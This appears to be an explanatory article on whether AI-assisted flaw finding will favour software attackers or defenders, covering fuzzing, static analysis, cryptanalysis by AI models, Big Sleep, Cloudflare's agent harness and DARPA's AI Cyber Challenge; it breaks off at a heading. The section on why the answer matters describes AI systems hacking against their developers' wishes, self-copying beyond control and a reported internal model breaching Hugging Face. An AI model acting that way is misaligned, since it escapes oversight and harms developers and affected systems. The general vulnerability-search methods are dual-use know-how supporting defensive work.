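# Can software security stay ahead of AI-driven hacking?

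## The claim of unbreakable software and the case against it

Software security means keeping programs from doing what their owners forbid, even when a stranger sends them hostile input. For most of the internet's history, attackers have had an easier job than defenders. It is now unclear whether that will last, because both sides can use AI models that read and write code. Some engineers and researchers expect AI to find and remove the flaws in important programs until attackers have none left to exploit. Others expect attackers to find flaws faster than owners can fix them.

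### A small example

A hypothetical clinic has a web service where patients upload photographs of skin rashes. The program saves each photograph in a folder under the file name the sender chose, but the programmer forgot that a name can point to a different folder. This oversight is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone break a security rule. The rule here is that patients may only add pictures. An outsider who notices the mistake could prepare an upload that replaces one of the service's own files and so changes what the program does. That upload is an exploit, meaning an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something its author should not have. The flaw can sit in the code for years without harm until someone uses an exploit to gain access, perhaps to every patient's records.

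The login form, the search box and the library that shrinks the pictures all take in data that a stranger can shape, just as the upload page does. Together, such points make up the service's attack surface. *Attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. If the clinic deletes the search box, its attack surface shrinks, even if the search box had no flaw.

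A patch is a change to the code that removes a flaw. Here, a few lines could make the service ignore the sender's file name and generate its own. The flaw is a zero-day until the software's maker has learned of it and finished a fix. If four hundred other clinics run the same program, publishing the patch lets them all fix the flaw, but also lets any attentive attacker find it. The flaw is then an n-day, which means a public fix exists but some machines still lack it. Each clinic stays exposed during its patch window, the time from the publication of the flaw or its fix until the clinic installs the fix. This may take years if the clinic's only technician has left.

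### The defenders' argument

The optimistic case rests on a difference between programs and physical locks. A lock has moving parts with small gaps between them, and better manufacture makes picking slower without making it impossible. No law of nature puts a gap in a program. Once the upload function can no longer write outside its folder, no amount of skill will make it do so. Set out with its premises, the argument runs:

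1. A program is a finite text, so it contains a finite number of flaws.
2. Whoever finds a flaw can remove it for good.
3. Defenders can search their own code before they release it, with AI as capable as the attackers'.
4. Therefore a defender who searches long enough reaches a state in which no flaws remain. The attacker has no matching end state, since a patch can undo any success.

A 2023 forum exchange contains both this argument and most of the answers to it. It began with *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023), in which a machine-learning researcher forecast the properties of large AI models in 2030. Steinhardt thought they would surpass people at hacking. A model can search large bodies of code more thoroughly than a person can. It can also easily check whether an exploit works, so it could practise on open-source programs before attacking a real target. He estimated that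 the organisation that trained such a model could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human-speed work in 2.4 months, and concluded that the model could attack many targets in parallel.

A commenter objected that hacking, unlike mathematics research, has an opponent, and that defenders could run the same model and patch what it found. In the commenter's example, an attacker who spends 100 hours looking for flaws has a chance against a defender who spends 10 hours securing the system, but an attacker who spends 100,000 hours has a much worse chance against a defender who spends 1,000 hours on a system of similar size. The commenter added that at some point the defender can turn to formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification.

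Those figures are less favourable to the defender than they look, because the attacker's lead in hours has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold. Whether the commenter is right depends on how hard the remaining flaws are to find. If each tenfold increase in effort turns up about as many new flaws as the one before, the attacker who spends 100,000 hours against the defender's 1,000 has twice as many flaws to himself as the attacker who spent 100 against 10, and the commenter is wrong. The commenter is right if almost no flaw takes more than 1,000 hours to find. The premise that flaws are finite doesn't establish which of these holds for real programs.

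Other participants in the same discussion went further. One wrote that the defender has "a terminal state of being unhackable" and the hacker has none. Another argued that capable models will keep checking important software as they appear, so unless AI progress comes in one very sudden jump, each new generation will attack code that the previous one has already searched.

An older argument for the same hope doesn't depend on software running out of flaws. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), Bruce Schneier, a long-standing writer on security, argued that attackers had the advantage because defence relied on people. Attacks ran at computer speed, but telling a real attack from a false alarm took human judgement, which is slow and prone to fatigue. Schneier expected the balance to shift toward defence once computers could make that judgement too.

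The boldest claim that software can be made unbreakable appears in *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a forum thread about a 2023 debate between Hotz, a well-known hacker, and Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI. One participant in the thread argued that software proven free of every possible class of error would withstand any attacker, however intelligent. Others replied that real hardware differs from the ideal machine a proof describes, that specifications are very hard to write, and that an attacker who couldn't break the software might use physical means instead.

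Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made a similar claim in an April 2026 blog post, *The zero-days are numbered*. It reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had helped to identify. Work with an earlier Anthropic model had led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that finding all of them was coming within reach. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) attributed the post's most confident line, that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", to Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley. The count of 271 is good evidence that the search had become far more productive, but it does not measure how many flaws are left.

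### The reply

Critics can accept that programs are finite, because their case rests on the conditions under which people defend them. The first is an imbalance between attack and defense. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation written for decision makers in government and industry, an attacker needs to find and exploit only one vulnerability, while defenders must secure every asset and entry point at every stage.

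Most serious break-ins take several steps, and each of them has to work. This helps the defender, and the premise as stated leaves it out. *Core Collapse*, a 2026 paper by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls this structure an OR of ANDs, because the attacker succeeds if any one route succeeds, and a route succeeds only if all its steps do. In a simplified calculation with n independent routes of k steps each, where each step works with probability p, the chance of a breach is 1 − (1 − p^k)^n. With a thousand routes of three steps each, and a one-in-ten chance at each step, the attacker gets in about 63 percent of the time. Defences that halve the chance at each step bring this down to about 12 percent. An AI model that doubles the original chance at each step raises it above 99.9 percent. Real routes share steps and so are not independent, but the calculation illustrates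 how a modest change in skill on either side can decide the outcome.

Code also keeps changing. A patch removes one flaw for good, but next year the clinic's program will have new features and new versions of third-party libraries, any of which can bring flaws that nobody has searched for. A participant in the 2023 exchange challenged the hours calculation on this point, asking whether the defended system would stay "similarly sized" as the number of components and suppliers it depends on kept growing. The defenders' argument therefore has to assume that they can remove flaws faster than programmers add them, which is a stronger assumption than that the number of flaws is finite.

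Fixes also arrive late. One participant quoted a survey of 127 home routers from seven large vendors, which found flaws in every router and no security update in the previous year for 46 of them. The participant also cited a 2015 finding that, on average over four years, 87 percent of Android devices were open to attack by malicious apps because manufacturers had not passed on regular updates. Both figures are old and neither concerns AI, but the causes the participant described have little to do with how hard flaws are to find. The chip maker has moved on to its next chip, the company that assembled the router is adapting its product to that chip, and nobody is responsible for maintaining the old device. Owners seldom hear that an update exists.

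AI may widen this gap before it narrows it. The National Academies note that attackers can use AI to do reconnaissance and find flaws in fewer steps and less time, while defenders need care and agreement across teams to install patches and coordinate a response. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a 2026 forum essay, challenges those who expect good AI to stop bad AI by asking who guarantees that the defensive model will find every path first and defend everyone.

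### Three questions that people treat as one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a flawless system can exist, whether the systems that matter will become nearly flawless, and whether they will do so before attackers with strong AI act. A person can consistently answer yes to one and no to the next.

The argument that software has a terminal state shows only that a bug-free state can exist. A participant in the 2023 exchange conceded that defenders could reach it "in the asymptotic limit", but thought it unclear whom AI would help in the meantime. The example given was MD5, a method of computing short fingerprints of data, which stayed in security-sensitive systems for years after experts knew it was insecure. The reply was that engineering time had been expensive and AI would make it cheap. That is reasonable, but it is a prediction about what companies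 will do with cheap labour, and it doesn't follow from the number of flaws being finite.

Whether *nearly* flawless software is good enough depends on the attacker. Security theory has often assumed the most capable attacker possible. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* describes the attacker in such models as an "omnipotent programmer" who will discover any feasible attack, and questions whether that assumption is too strong. Actual attackers have limited skill and time, so a system with a few well-hidden flaws can survive because nobody able to find them has looked. A very capable AI model brings the actual attacker closer to the theoretical one. It might find the last few obscure flaws in a nearly flawless system and compromise it completely, though a truly flawless system would remain safe.

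Forecasts of when AI will favour attackers or defenders come with conditions. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, and think the advantage could shift to defenders later with sustained investment and coordination. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) called its own forecasts speculation and allowed that AI-assisted defence might bring abilities nobody yet anticipates. Six months later, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. In May, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) warned of a deluge of vulnerabilities hitting systems designed for a human pace. Schneier's two statements are consistent if defenders often fail to patch quickly. Others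 expect defenders to do better, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who made his case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025).

Participants in the 2023 exchange proposed giving defenders access to new models first, much as researchers who discover a flaw commonly warn the software's maker before they tell the public. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, limiting the initial release of Mythos Preview to a small group of industry partners, according to Ars Technica. Such a head start helps only the organisations that receive it, and only until attackers have a comparable model.

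### Why the answer matters

Computers control physical equipment, so a break-in can cause physical damage as well as expose data. *How Important is AI Hacking as LLMs Advance?*, a forum essay, quotes a 2022 warning by Hendrycks and Mazeika that AI could sharply lower the skill needed to attack power grids and other critical infrastructure. The essay adds that hackers could steal powerful AI models and adapt them for destructive purposes.

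The attacker may also be an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. Steinhardt's follow-up, *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, describes a hypothetical model with superhuman hacking skills that can copy itself wherever it finds enough computing power. For each of several catastrophic scenarios, Steinhardt estimated a chance of between 3 and 20 percent that something like it is possible. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*.

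Some people who worry about advanced AI do not rank hacking high among the dangers. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis judges that even at its peak, hacking might cause a very bad global disaster without ending the world, and that the median outcome is probably milder. The severity depends largely on whether the break-in is the whole harm or a step toward something else. A power cut caused by hacking ends when engineers restore the grid, but a model that has copied itself to machines outside its developer's control may be much harder to recover, and it can keep acting while people look for it.

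The argument that each new model will face code its predecessor has already searched is also weaker when the attacker is the new model itself. Developers run a new model on their own computers before releasing it. If they have checked those computers only with the previous model, any flaw that only the new model can find will still be there when it first runs.

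## What brute-force search can and cannot reach

The most obvious way to look for flaws is to run a program on every possible input. This would reach every flaw that an input can trigger, but for almost any real program it would never finish. A 100-byte input, about one sentence long, has 800 bits and therefore 2^800 possible values, or roughly 10^241. The photographs that patients send to the hypothetical clinic are thousands of times larger.

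Secret keys resist brute-force search for the same reason. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tested 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster would still need about ten billion years.

People still find flaws in programs every day, because a program treats most of its inputs alike. The clinic's upload page, for example, might reject any file that does not begin like a picture, running the same few instructions whatever the rest of the file contains. A searcher needs to try only one input from each group that the program handles the same way.

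### Fuzzing

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes fuzzing as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed. The simplest fuzzer feeds the program random bytes and records any crash. It needs no knowledge of the program, but a simple check on the input can stop it. If a program checks that a picture file begins with four fixed bytes, random data passes about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so the code behind the check goes almost untested.

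Coverage-guided fuzzers get further by recording which branches of the program each input reaches. A branch is one of the ways the program can go at a point where it makes a decision. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, a study of what such searches cost, describe two popular fuzzers of this type, AFL and LibFuzzer. Leaving out their differences, the loop runs as follows:

1. Start with a collection of inputs, such as a few small pictures.
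2. Pick one and change it at random, for instance by overwriting a byte.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record the branches it takes.
4. If the program crashes, save the input for a person to examine.
5. If the input reached a new branch, or reached a known one sufficiently more often than before, add it to the collection. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2.

Step 5 breaks one large guess into several small ones. Suppose the program checks the four bytes one after another, and the fuzzer starts from a 100-byte file in which all four are wrong. If each change overwrites one random byte with a random value, the fuzzer gets the first byte right about once in 25,600 tries. It keeps that file and works on the second byte. Getting all four right takes about 100,000 tries on average, compared with 4.3 billion if the fuzzer had to guess them all at once. The advantage disappears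 if the program compares all four bytes in one operation, because a partly correct file then reaches no new branch.

By 2020 Google had been fuzzing its own software and open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines for over three years. Böhme and Falk cite about 16,000 bugs found this way in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects.

A fuzzer can report only what it recognises as a failure, such as a crash. The clinic's upload flaw doesn't crash the program, which saves the file in the wrong folder and carries on. Sanitizers are part of the remedy. Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe them as tools that insert extra checks into a program to expose bugs. They suit memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, because much the same rule applies to every program. Somebody has to write a separate check for the rule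 that patients may only add pictures, because that rule is specific to the clinic's program.

### Symbolic execution and static analysis

A fuzzer that makes random changes to a program's input rarely gets past some checks. Suppose the program continues only if three times a 32-bit number in the input, plus seven, equals 40,000. A random guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right, but anyone who reads the code can work out that the number is 13,331.

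Symbolic execution automates that reasoning. A tool treats the input as an unknown, follows one path through the program and records the condition that each branch imposes. It gives the conditions to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them. If the solver finds some, they form an input that takes that path. To get an input for a different path, the tool changes one condition and solves again. Böhme and Cadar call fuzzing built on this technique white-box fuzzing.

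The difficulty is the number of paths, which doubles with each independent yes-or-no decision. A program with 40 such decisions in a row has about 1.1 trillion paths, and a loop that makes one decision for each byte of a 100-byte input has 2^100. Tools merge similar paths, limit loops or choose which paths to follow first, but in practice they still leave much of a large program unexplored. Some conditions are also too hard for the solver. If a program accepts only data with a particular cryptographic fingerprint, the solver would have to break the fingerprinting method to find data the program accepts.

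Static analysis examines code without running it. An analyser for the clinic's program might mark everything a stranger supplies as untrusted, follow that data from function to function, and report any place where it determines where a file is saved. This would catch the upload flaw without any test input. The analyser can cover all paths at once because it approximates. It might record only that a number is positive, for example, and not its exact value. Approximating also causes false alarms. The analyser might flag a corrected version of the program because its approximation doesn't capture that an added check has made the file name harmless. Its makers can tune it to report less, but then it is likely to miss real flaws.

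### What Rice's theorem forbids

Better engineering can improve this trade-off but cannot remove it. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever write outside its folder. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any calculation that does not touch files ever finishes. We would build a program that runs the calculation and, if it finishes, writes one file outside the folder, and then run the checker on that program. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every calculation, whether it finishes.

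This result applies only to a single method that must give a correct yes or no for every program, so it doesn't show that perfect security is impossible. It doesn't apply to an analyser that may answer "don't know", or to a proof about one particular program. Programmers can also write code in a restricted style that makes its properties easy to check, for example by giving every loop a fixed limit so that the program always finishes. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could examine every state of the machine, but there are so many states that this is as hopeless as trying 2^800 inputs.

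The theorem does not stop anyone from finding flaws either. Given unlimited time, a person who tries inputs one after another will eventually trigger any flaw that some input can trigger. But no general method can show that none are left. This is a bigger problem for a defender who wants a guarantee than for an attacker who wants one way in.

### What each further flaw costs

Böhme and Falk measured how quickly the returns from fuzzing diminish. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's platform for fuzzing open-source software, and repeated each run four times. They ran it twenty times on each of 25 other programs with a known vulnerability. They also ran AFL on six programs, usually for 96 hours. The study took more than four years of processor time.

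Böhme and Falk simulated the larger fleets of machines in their study. To represent twice as many machines, they divided every time stamp by two, as if the machines shared each discovery instantly. Real machines lose time coordinating, so the study's estimates of how many machines are needed are lower bounds.

With 512 machines, the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities that one machine had found in the 25 programs fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. This result follows almost directly from how the study scales time, so we learn little from it alone.

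Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of new vulnerabilities, so finding linearly more of them in the same time took exponentially more machines. A straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for more than 97 percent of the variation. In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, 25,000 machines have stopped finding new bugs after a month, and 2.5 million machines then find five. If this relationship holds, finding another five within a month would take about 250 million machines.

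The amount of code reached often grew even more slowly. On Wireshark, a program that inspects network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, a library for reading XML, coverage rose unexpectedly at larger scales, and three-month runs showed two phases of growth. A fuzzer that has stopped making progress may therefore still have code left to reach.

The number of inputs needed rises steeply because flaws differ enormously in how often a random input triggers them. If an input triggers a flaw with probability p, the chance of finding it within n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 63 percent when n equals 1/p. If a program has four flaws, triggered by one input in a million, ten million, a hundred million and a billion, each takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the one before. Reid (2020), in *Fuzzing*, a set of reading notes on the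 study, repeats a comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one is harder.

The commenter in the 2023 exchange who compared attackers' and defenders' hours relied on hard-to-find flaws being rare. Böhme and Falk's data suggest otherwise, since with an unchanged fuzzer, each tenfold increase in effort finds about as many new flaws as the last.

### The reliability of tested software

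Research on ordinary software failures had found a similar pattern decades earlier. A bug that random tests trigger at rate E survives t tests with probability e^(−Et), so a program with a single bug should become reliable very quickly. Yet a review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems found that the failure rate of large systems fell only in proportion to 1/t.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) explained this in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*. A large program contains bugs with very different failure rates. Testing for t hours removes most of the bugs that cause a failure more than once every t hours. Many rarer bugs remain, and together they contribute a failure rate of about k/t, where k is a constant. Testing for ten times as long removes the most frequent of these, but even rarer bugs still cause failures.

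If k is 5 for a program, then after 1,000 hours of testing and repair it fails at a rate of 5/1,000 per hour, or once every 200 hours. After 10,000 hours, it fails once every 2,000 hours. To raise the average time between failures to 10,000 hours, the testers need 50,000 hours, which is nearly six years on one machine. In the same model, the number of bugs falls by k times the natural logarithm of the factor by which testing time increases. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours therefore removes about 11.5 bugs, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 removes another 11.5 but takes ten times as much testing.

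The law assumes that testers fix every bug they trigger and have run far more tests than the program had bugs, but far fewer than it has possible inputs. Brady and colleagues add that rarely used code contributes as much to the failure rate as heavily used code, because testers also run it less often.

The law's main limitation for security is that it describes random tests, and attackers don't choose inputs at random. A program that fails once in 2,000 hours of normal use may fail on the first input an attacker prepares. Brady and colleagues observe a milder version of this among testers. After one team reaches the point of diminishing returns, another tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly.

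### Why cryptography beats search

Encryption is the clearest case in which defence has beaten brute-force search. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but adds almost no work for the user's computer. AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key, scrambles the data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key. With a 256-bit key it uses 14 rounds, and there are 3.4 × 10^38 times as many possible keys.

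A good cipher also doesn't reveal when a guessed key is nearly right. Decrypting a message with a key that has 127 of its 128 bits correct produces the same sort of gibberish as using a random key. An attacker guessing keys therefore has no sign of progress like the new branches a fuzzer uses to guide its search.

This leaves attackers looking for weaknesses in the mathematics. Nobody has proved that the problems behind the common ciphers are as hard as they appear, and people trust these ciphers largely because many years of attempts to solve the problems have failed. In 2026, AI models began to contribute to those attempts.

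The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview developed, each for about $100,000 in computing charges. The first targets HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures that experts had reviewed for more than two years. The model found a better attack in 60 hours by using a mathematical symmetry the experts had missed. The second improves on the best attacks against a weakened version of AES-128, which uses 7 of the usual 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. Even a factor of 800 is equivalent to shortening the 128-bit key by less than 10 bits, and the three additional rounds in the full version still protect real users. Anthropic said that neither result affected systems in use.

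In November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that drew on work by unreleased Claude models. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), one of them presented a new quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. At the key sizes in use, the algorithm is much slower than existing attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, notes that even those attacks are far beyond practical reach. Anthropic reported no improved attack using ordinary computers.

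The result still matters because it weakens the usual remedy of making keys larger. The review group explained that scaling up these standards in a certain way would add much less security against quantum attack than cryptographers had believed. The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. An attack with this kind of growth might take n^(log₂ n) steps, so doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the work from 2^100 to 2^121 steps. If the attack took 2^n steps, the same doubling would square the work. The review group expects improvements to the algorithm soon, though it is unclear whether they will make real systems easier to break. iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* quotes the cryptographer Bart Preneel, who thinks a real threat would take "many more breakthroughs", and surprising ones.

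Rumours before the announcement went much further, claiming that an AI had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects online banking. Metz reported in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody had found a practical break. The experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

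US officials were less reassuring. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a joint statement in which three government bodies said AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though these did not create an immediate and widespread threat. NIST (2026) remained confident in its post-quantum standards but said cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections. By early December 2026, AI had not publicly broken any widely used cipher, but it had reduced confidence in some of the underlying mathematics. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, told The Standard (*AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*) that it would take a miracle for all of today's cryptography to come through unscathed.

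### Blind search and guided search

Mythos Preview made progress on the weakened AES by looking for a better method, which no realistic amount of extra key guessing would have supplied. The same distinction applies to searches for software flaws. A blind search generates inputs by a fixed recipe, so the number of inputs needed to find a flaw depends on how often that recipe triggers it. Coverage feedback improves the recipe as the fuzzer runs, but it uses information only from the program being tested, not from programs tested before.

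A guided search starts with expectations about where programmers make mistakes. Suppose a particular three-character sequence in the file name triggers the clinic's upload flaw. Random bytes in the right position would match it about once in 17 million tries, and an ordinary fuzzer would not notice the match because nothing crashes. A programmer who has seen the mistake before will suspect it after reading that the program lets strangers choose the names of the files it saves.

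The exponential growth in effort that Böhme and Falk measured applies to a fuzzer that stays the same, and the k/t law assumes a fixed pattern of tests. Neither limits what a different search method can find, for example an AI model that has learned from huge amounts of code what flaws tend to look like. A flaw that a fuzzer triggers once in a billion inputs may be among the first that such a model reports. Once the model has found the flaws that resemble those in its training data, further flaws may also take steeply increasing effort to find, but fuzzing data cannot show when this would happen.

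## How AI systems find flaws in code

A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers use one to search for flaws by building an agent, a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's text and feeds the results back to the model. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) lists the usual actions: searching and reading source files, following data from function to function, and running code and tests.

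Given the hypothetical clinic's program, an agent might work as follows:

1. It reads the upload code and notes that the sender chooses the name under which the program saves the file.
2. It guesses at something the programmer took for granted, namely that a name never points to another folder.
3. It compares the code with flaws from the model's training data. Many programs have contained this mistake, so the guess is worth a test.
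4. It prepares an upload that should land outside the folder and sends it to a private copy of the service.
5. It looks for the file. If the file is in the wrong place, the agent has its proof. If not, the agent reads the error message or the code that stopped the upload, and revises the guess or drops it.

A fuzzer runs inputs without testing a particular guess, and it can run thousands in the time an AI agent needs for one. However, the agent can recognise failures that don't cause a crash, such as a file ending up in the wrong place, because it has read enough of the code to work out where the file should have gone.

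AI agents do much better when they can run their attempts and see the results. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work out inputs for 22 real C and C++ programs, compared seven configurations of the coding agent Claude Code with and without this feedback. The configurations passed an average of 36.4 percent of the tasks with feedback and 19.3 percent without it.

### Big Sleep and the search for variants

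In October 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google's security group Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind, found a memory-safety error in the database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of this type in widely used software.

The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code, along with the programmers' descriptions of them, and asked it to look for related problems that the changes had left unfixed. In the successful run, the agent read one change and named two functions that might mishandle a query's conditions. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension missing from the team's copy of SQLite. The agent then searched the code for a built-in feature to use instead and wrote a new query, which crashed the program.

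The crash came from a different function. SQLite uses the value −1 as a marker in a field that otherwise holds a column number. This function treated the marker as an ordinary column number, so it wrote to memory outside its storage. The agent's guess had been vague before the crash, but afterward it explained the cause accurately. The flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release.

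Project Zero then tried to find the same flaw with the fuzzer AFL and failed after 150 hours of processor time. This is weaker evidence for agents than it looks, because AFL works poorly on text formats such as database queries, where most random changes produce input that the program rejects at once. Google's long-running fuzzing of SQLite had missed the flaw because its test set-ups left out the affected feature or used an older version of it. The Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective.

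Google Cloud later reported that the AI agent Big Sleep had used intelligence about attackers' activity to find a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about, shortly before they were expected to use it. The intelligence narrowed the search, so the case doesn't show what the agent would have found without it.

Variant search starts from a known flaw or a recent fix and looks for similar flaws. Project Zero chose it because attackers kept using close variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and because a concrete starting point makes the task easier for a model than an open-ended search. The fix shows what the programmer had wrongly assumed. The agent states that assumption in general terms, looks for other code that relies on it, and tests each candidate.

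A published fix can put other programs at risk, even unrelated ones, by revealing a mistake they share. Suppose the clinic's supplier patches the upload page. An agent can see from the patch that the program used file names from strangers without checking them. It can then look for the same mistake in the page for referral letters, in the supplier's other products, and in unrelated programs that accept files. A text search would find only near-copies of the faulty lines, but a model may recognise the mistake in different wording or in another programming language.

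In a 2025 competition, described below, the organisers placed five memory-safety errors that shared a pattern in one large function of shadowsocks, a program for routing internet traffic. Three of the competing systems fixed errors without having an input that triggered them, in some cases by recognising the pattern and correcting every instance together.

### Why a large program needs many agents

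Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company, which carries web traffic for millions of sites and sells security services, ran Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories, each containing the source files for a project. Cloudflare's engineers had started using AI to search for vulnerabilities the previous year, by pointing an ordinary coding agent at a repository and telling it to find them. They estimate that one session of this kind usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository. At that rate, covering the whole repository once would take about a thousand sessions, even if none overlapped.

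A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. When that space fills up, a coding agent condenses its earlier notes and may lose a finding that would have mattered later. The agent also pursues one idea at a time, which suits adding a feature, but a security review needs thousands of narrow checks, each pairing one type of attack with one part of the program.

Cloudflare therefore built a harness, meaning software around the model that splits up its work, gives it tools and checks its results. The harness has eight stages:

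1. **Recon.** An agent reads the whole repository, with helper agents for each subsystem. It writes a description of where outside data enters and which parts trust each other, and draws up the first list of tasks.
2. **Hunt.** About fifty agents work at the same time, each looking for one type of attack in one area. They can compile and run test code in a private directory.
3. **Validate.** A separate agent with different instructions rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding. It cannot report findings of its own.
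4. **Gapfill.** Areas that the hunters touched but did not examine thoroughly go back on the list.
5. **Dedupe.** The harness merges findings that have the same cause.
6. **Trace.** If a flaw is in a shared library, more agents check each program that uses the library to see whether an outsider's data can reach it.
7. **Feedback.** Where the data can reach the flaw, the harness creates new hunting tasks in the affected program.
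8. **Report.** An agent writes up the result in a fixed format.

Cloudflare considers tracing the most important stage, because a flaw that no outsider can reach may not need an urgent fix. Its engineers also found that the model did better when they asked separately whether code was faulty and whether an attacker could reach it. The post explains the design but doesn't show how well it performs, since it gives no count of findings or rate of false reports. Cloudflare has since built a commercial service on the harness.

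The choice of model also affects which flaws a search finds. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, a report by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a trial in which several models examined the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. A defender whose model finds no flaws may therefore still have some that an attacker could find with a different model.

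### The AI Cyber Challenge

These vendors chose their own targets and counted their own successes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a more controlled test. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in real open-source programs without human help. Seven teams reached the final in 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for calls to language models. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs, so they knew many of the flaws in advance.

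Published counts of the flaws planted in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge differ. Early material, including DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, gives 70, of which the teams found 77 percent. A later correction in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lowers the total to 63. The teams found 54 of these, or 86 percent, and patched 43, or 68 percent. The 68 percent is a share of all 63 flaws, although one sentence on the same page describes it as a share of the flaws found, which would be about 80 percent. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37 percent and patched 25 percent.

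The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18. *SoK*, an analysis of the final by competitors and organisers (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports 25 across ten projects.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is an average over all successful submissions, including patches and judgements on other tools' reports, so it is not the cost of finding a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count. That $5,000 includes the cost of patching and of teams often finding the same flaws.

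To learn how much the language models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer on the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions, for up to six hours per test program on 16 processor cores. Over three runs, it found 34 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to language models. Reaching some of these flaws required compressed or encoded data, or files in formats that random changes almost always break. The models could work out the format from the source code and write a program to produce a valid file.

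For 15 of those 22 flaws, the organisers told the systems which recent change to the code to examine. This resembles a developer checking new code before release, but it is easier than searching a whole program. Most of the planted flaws were also modelled on past flaws, which favours a system trained on those past flaws.

The final ranking is weak evidence of which search method is best. The winner scored nearly 80 percent more than the runner-up, but most of the gap between teams came from differences in reliability. Several systems stalled or failed partway through, possibly because the network analysis program Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system using only standard techniques would have placed in the top three if it had kept running.

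### Two scans by security companies

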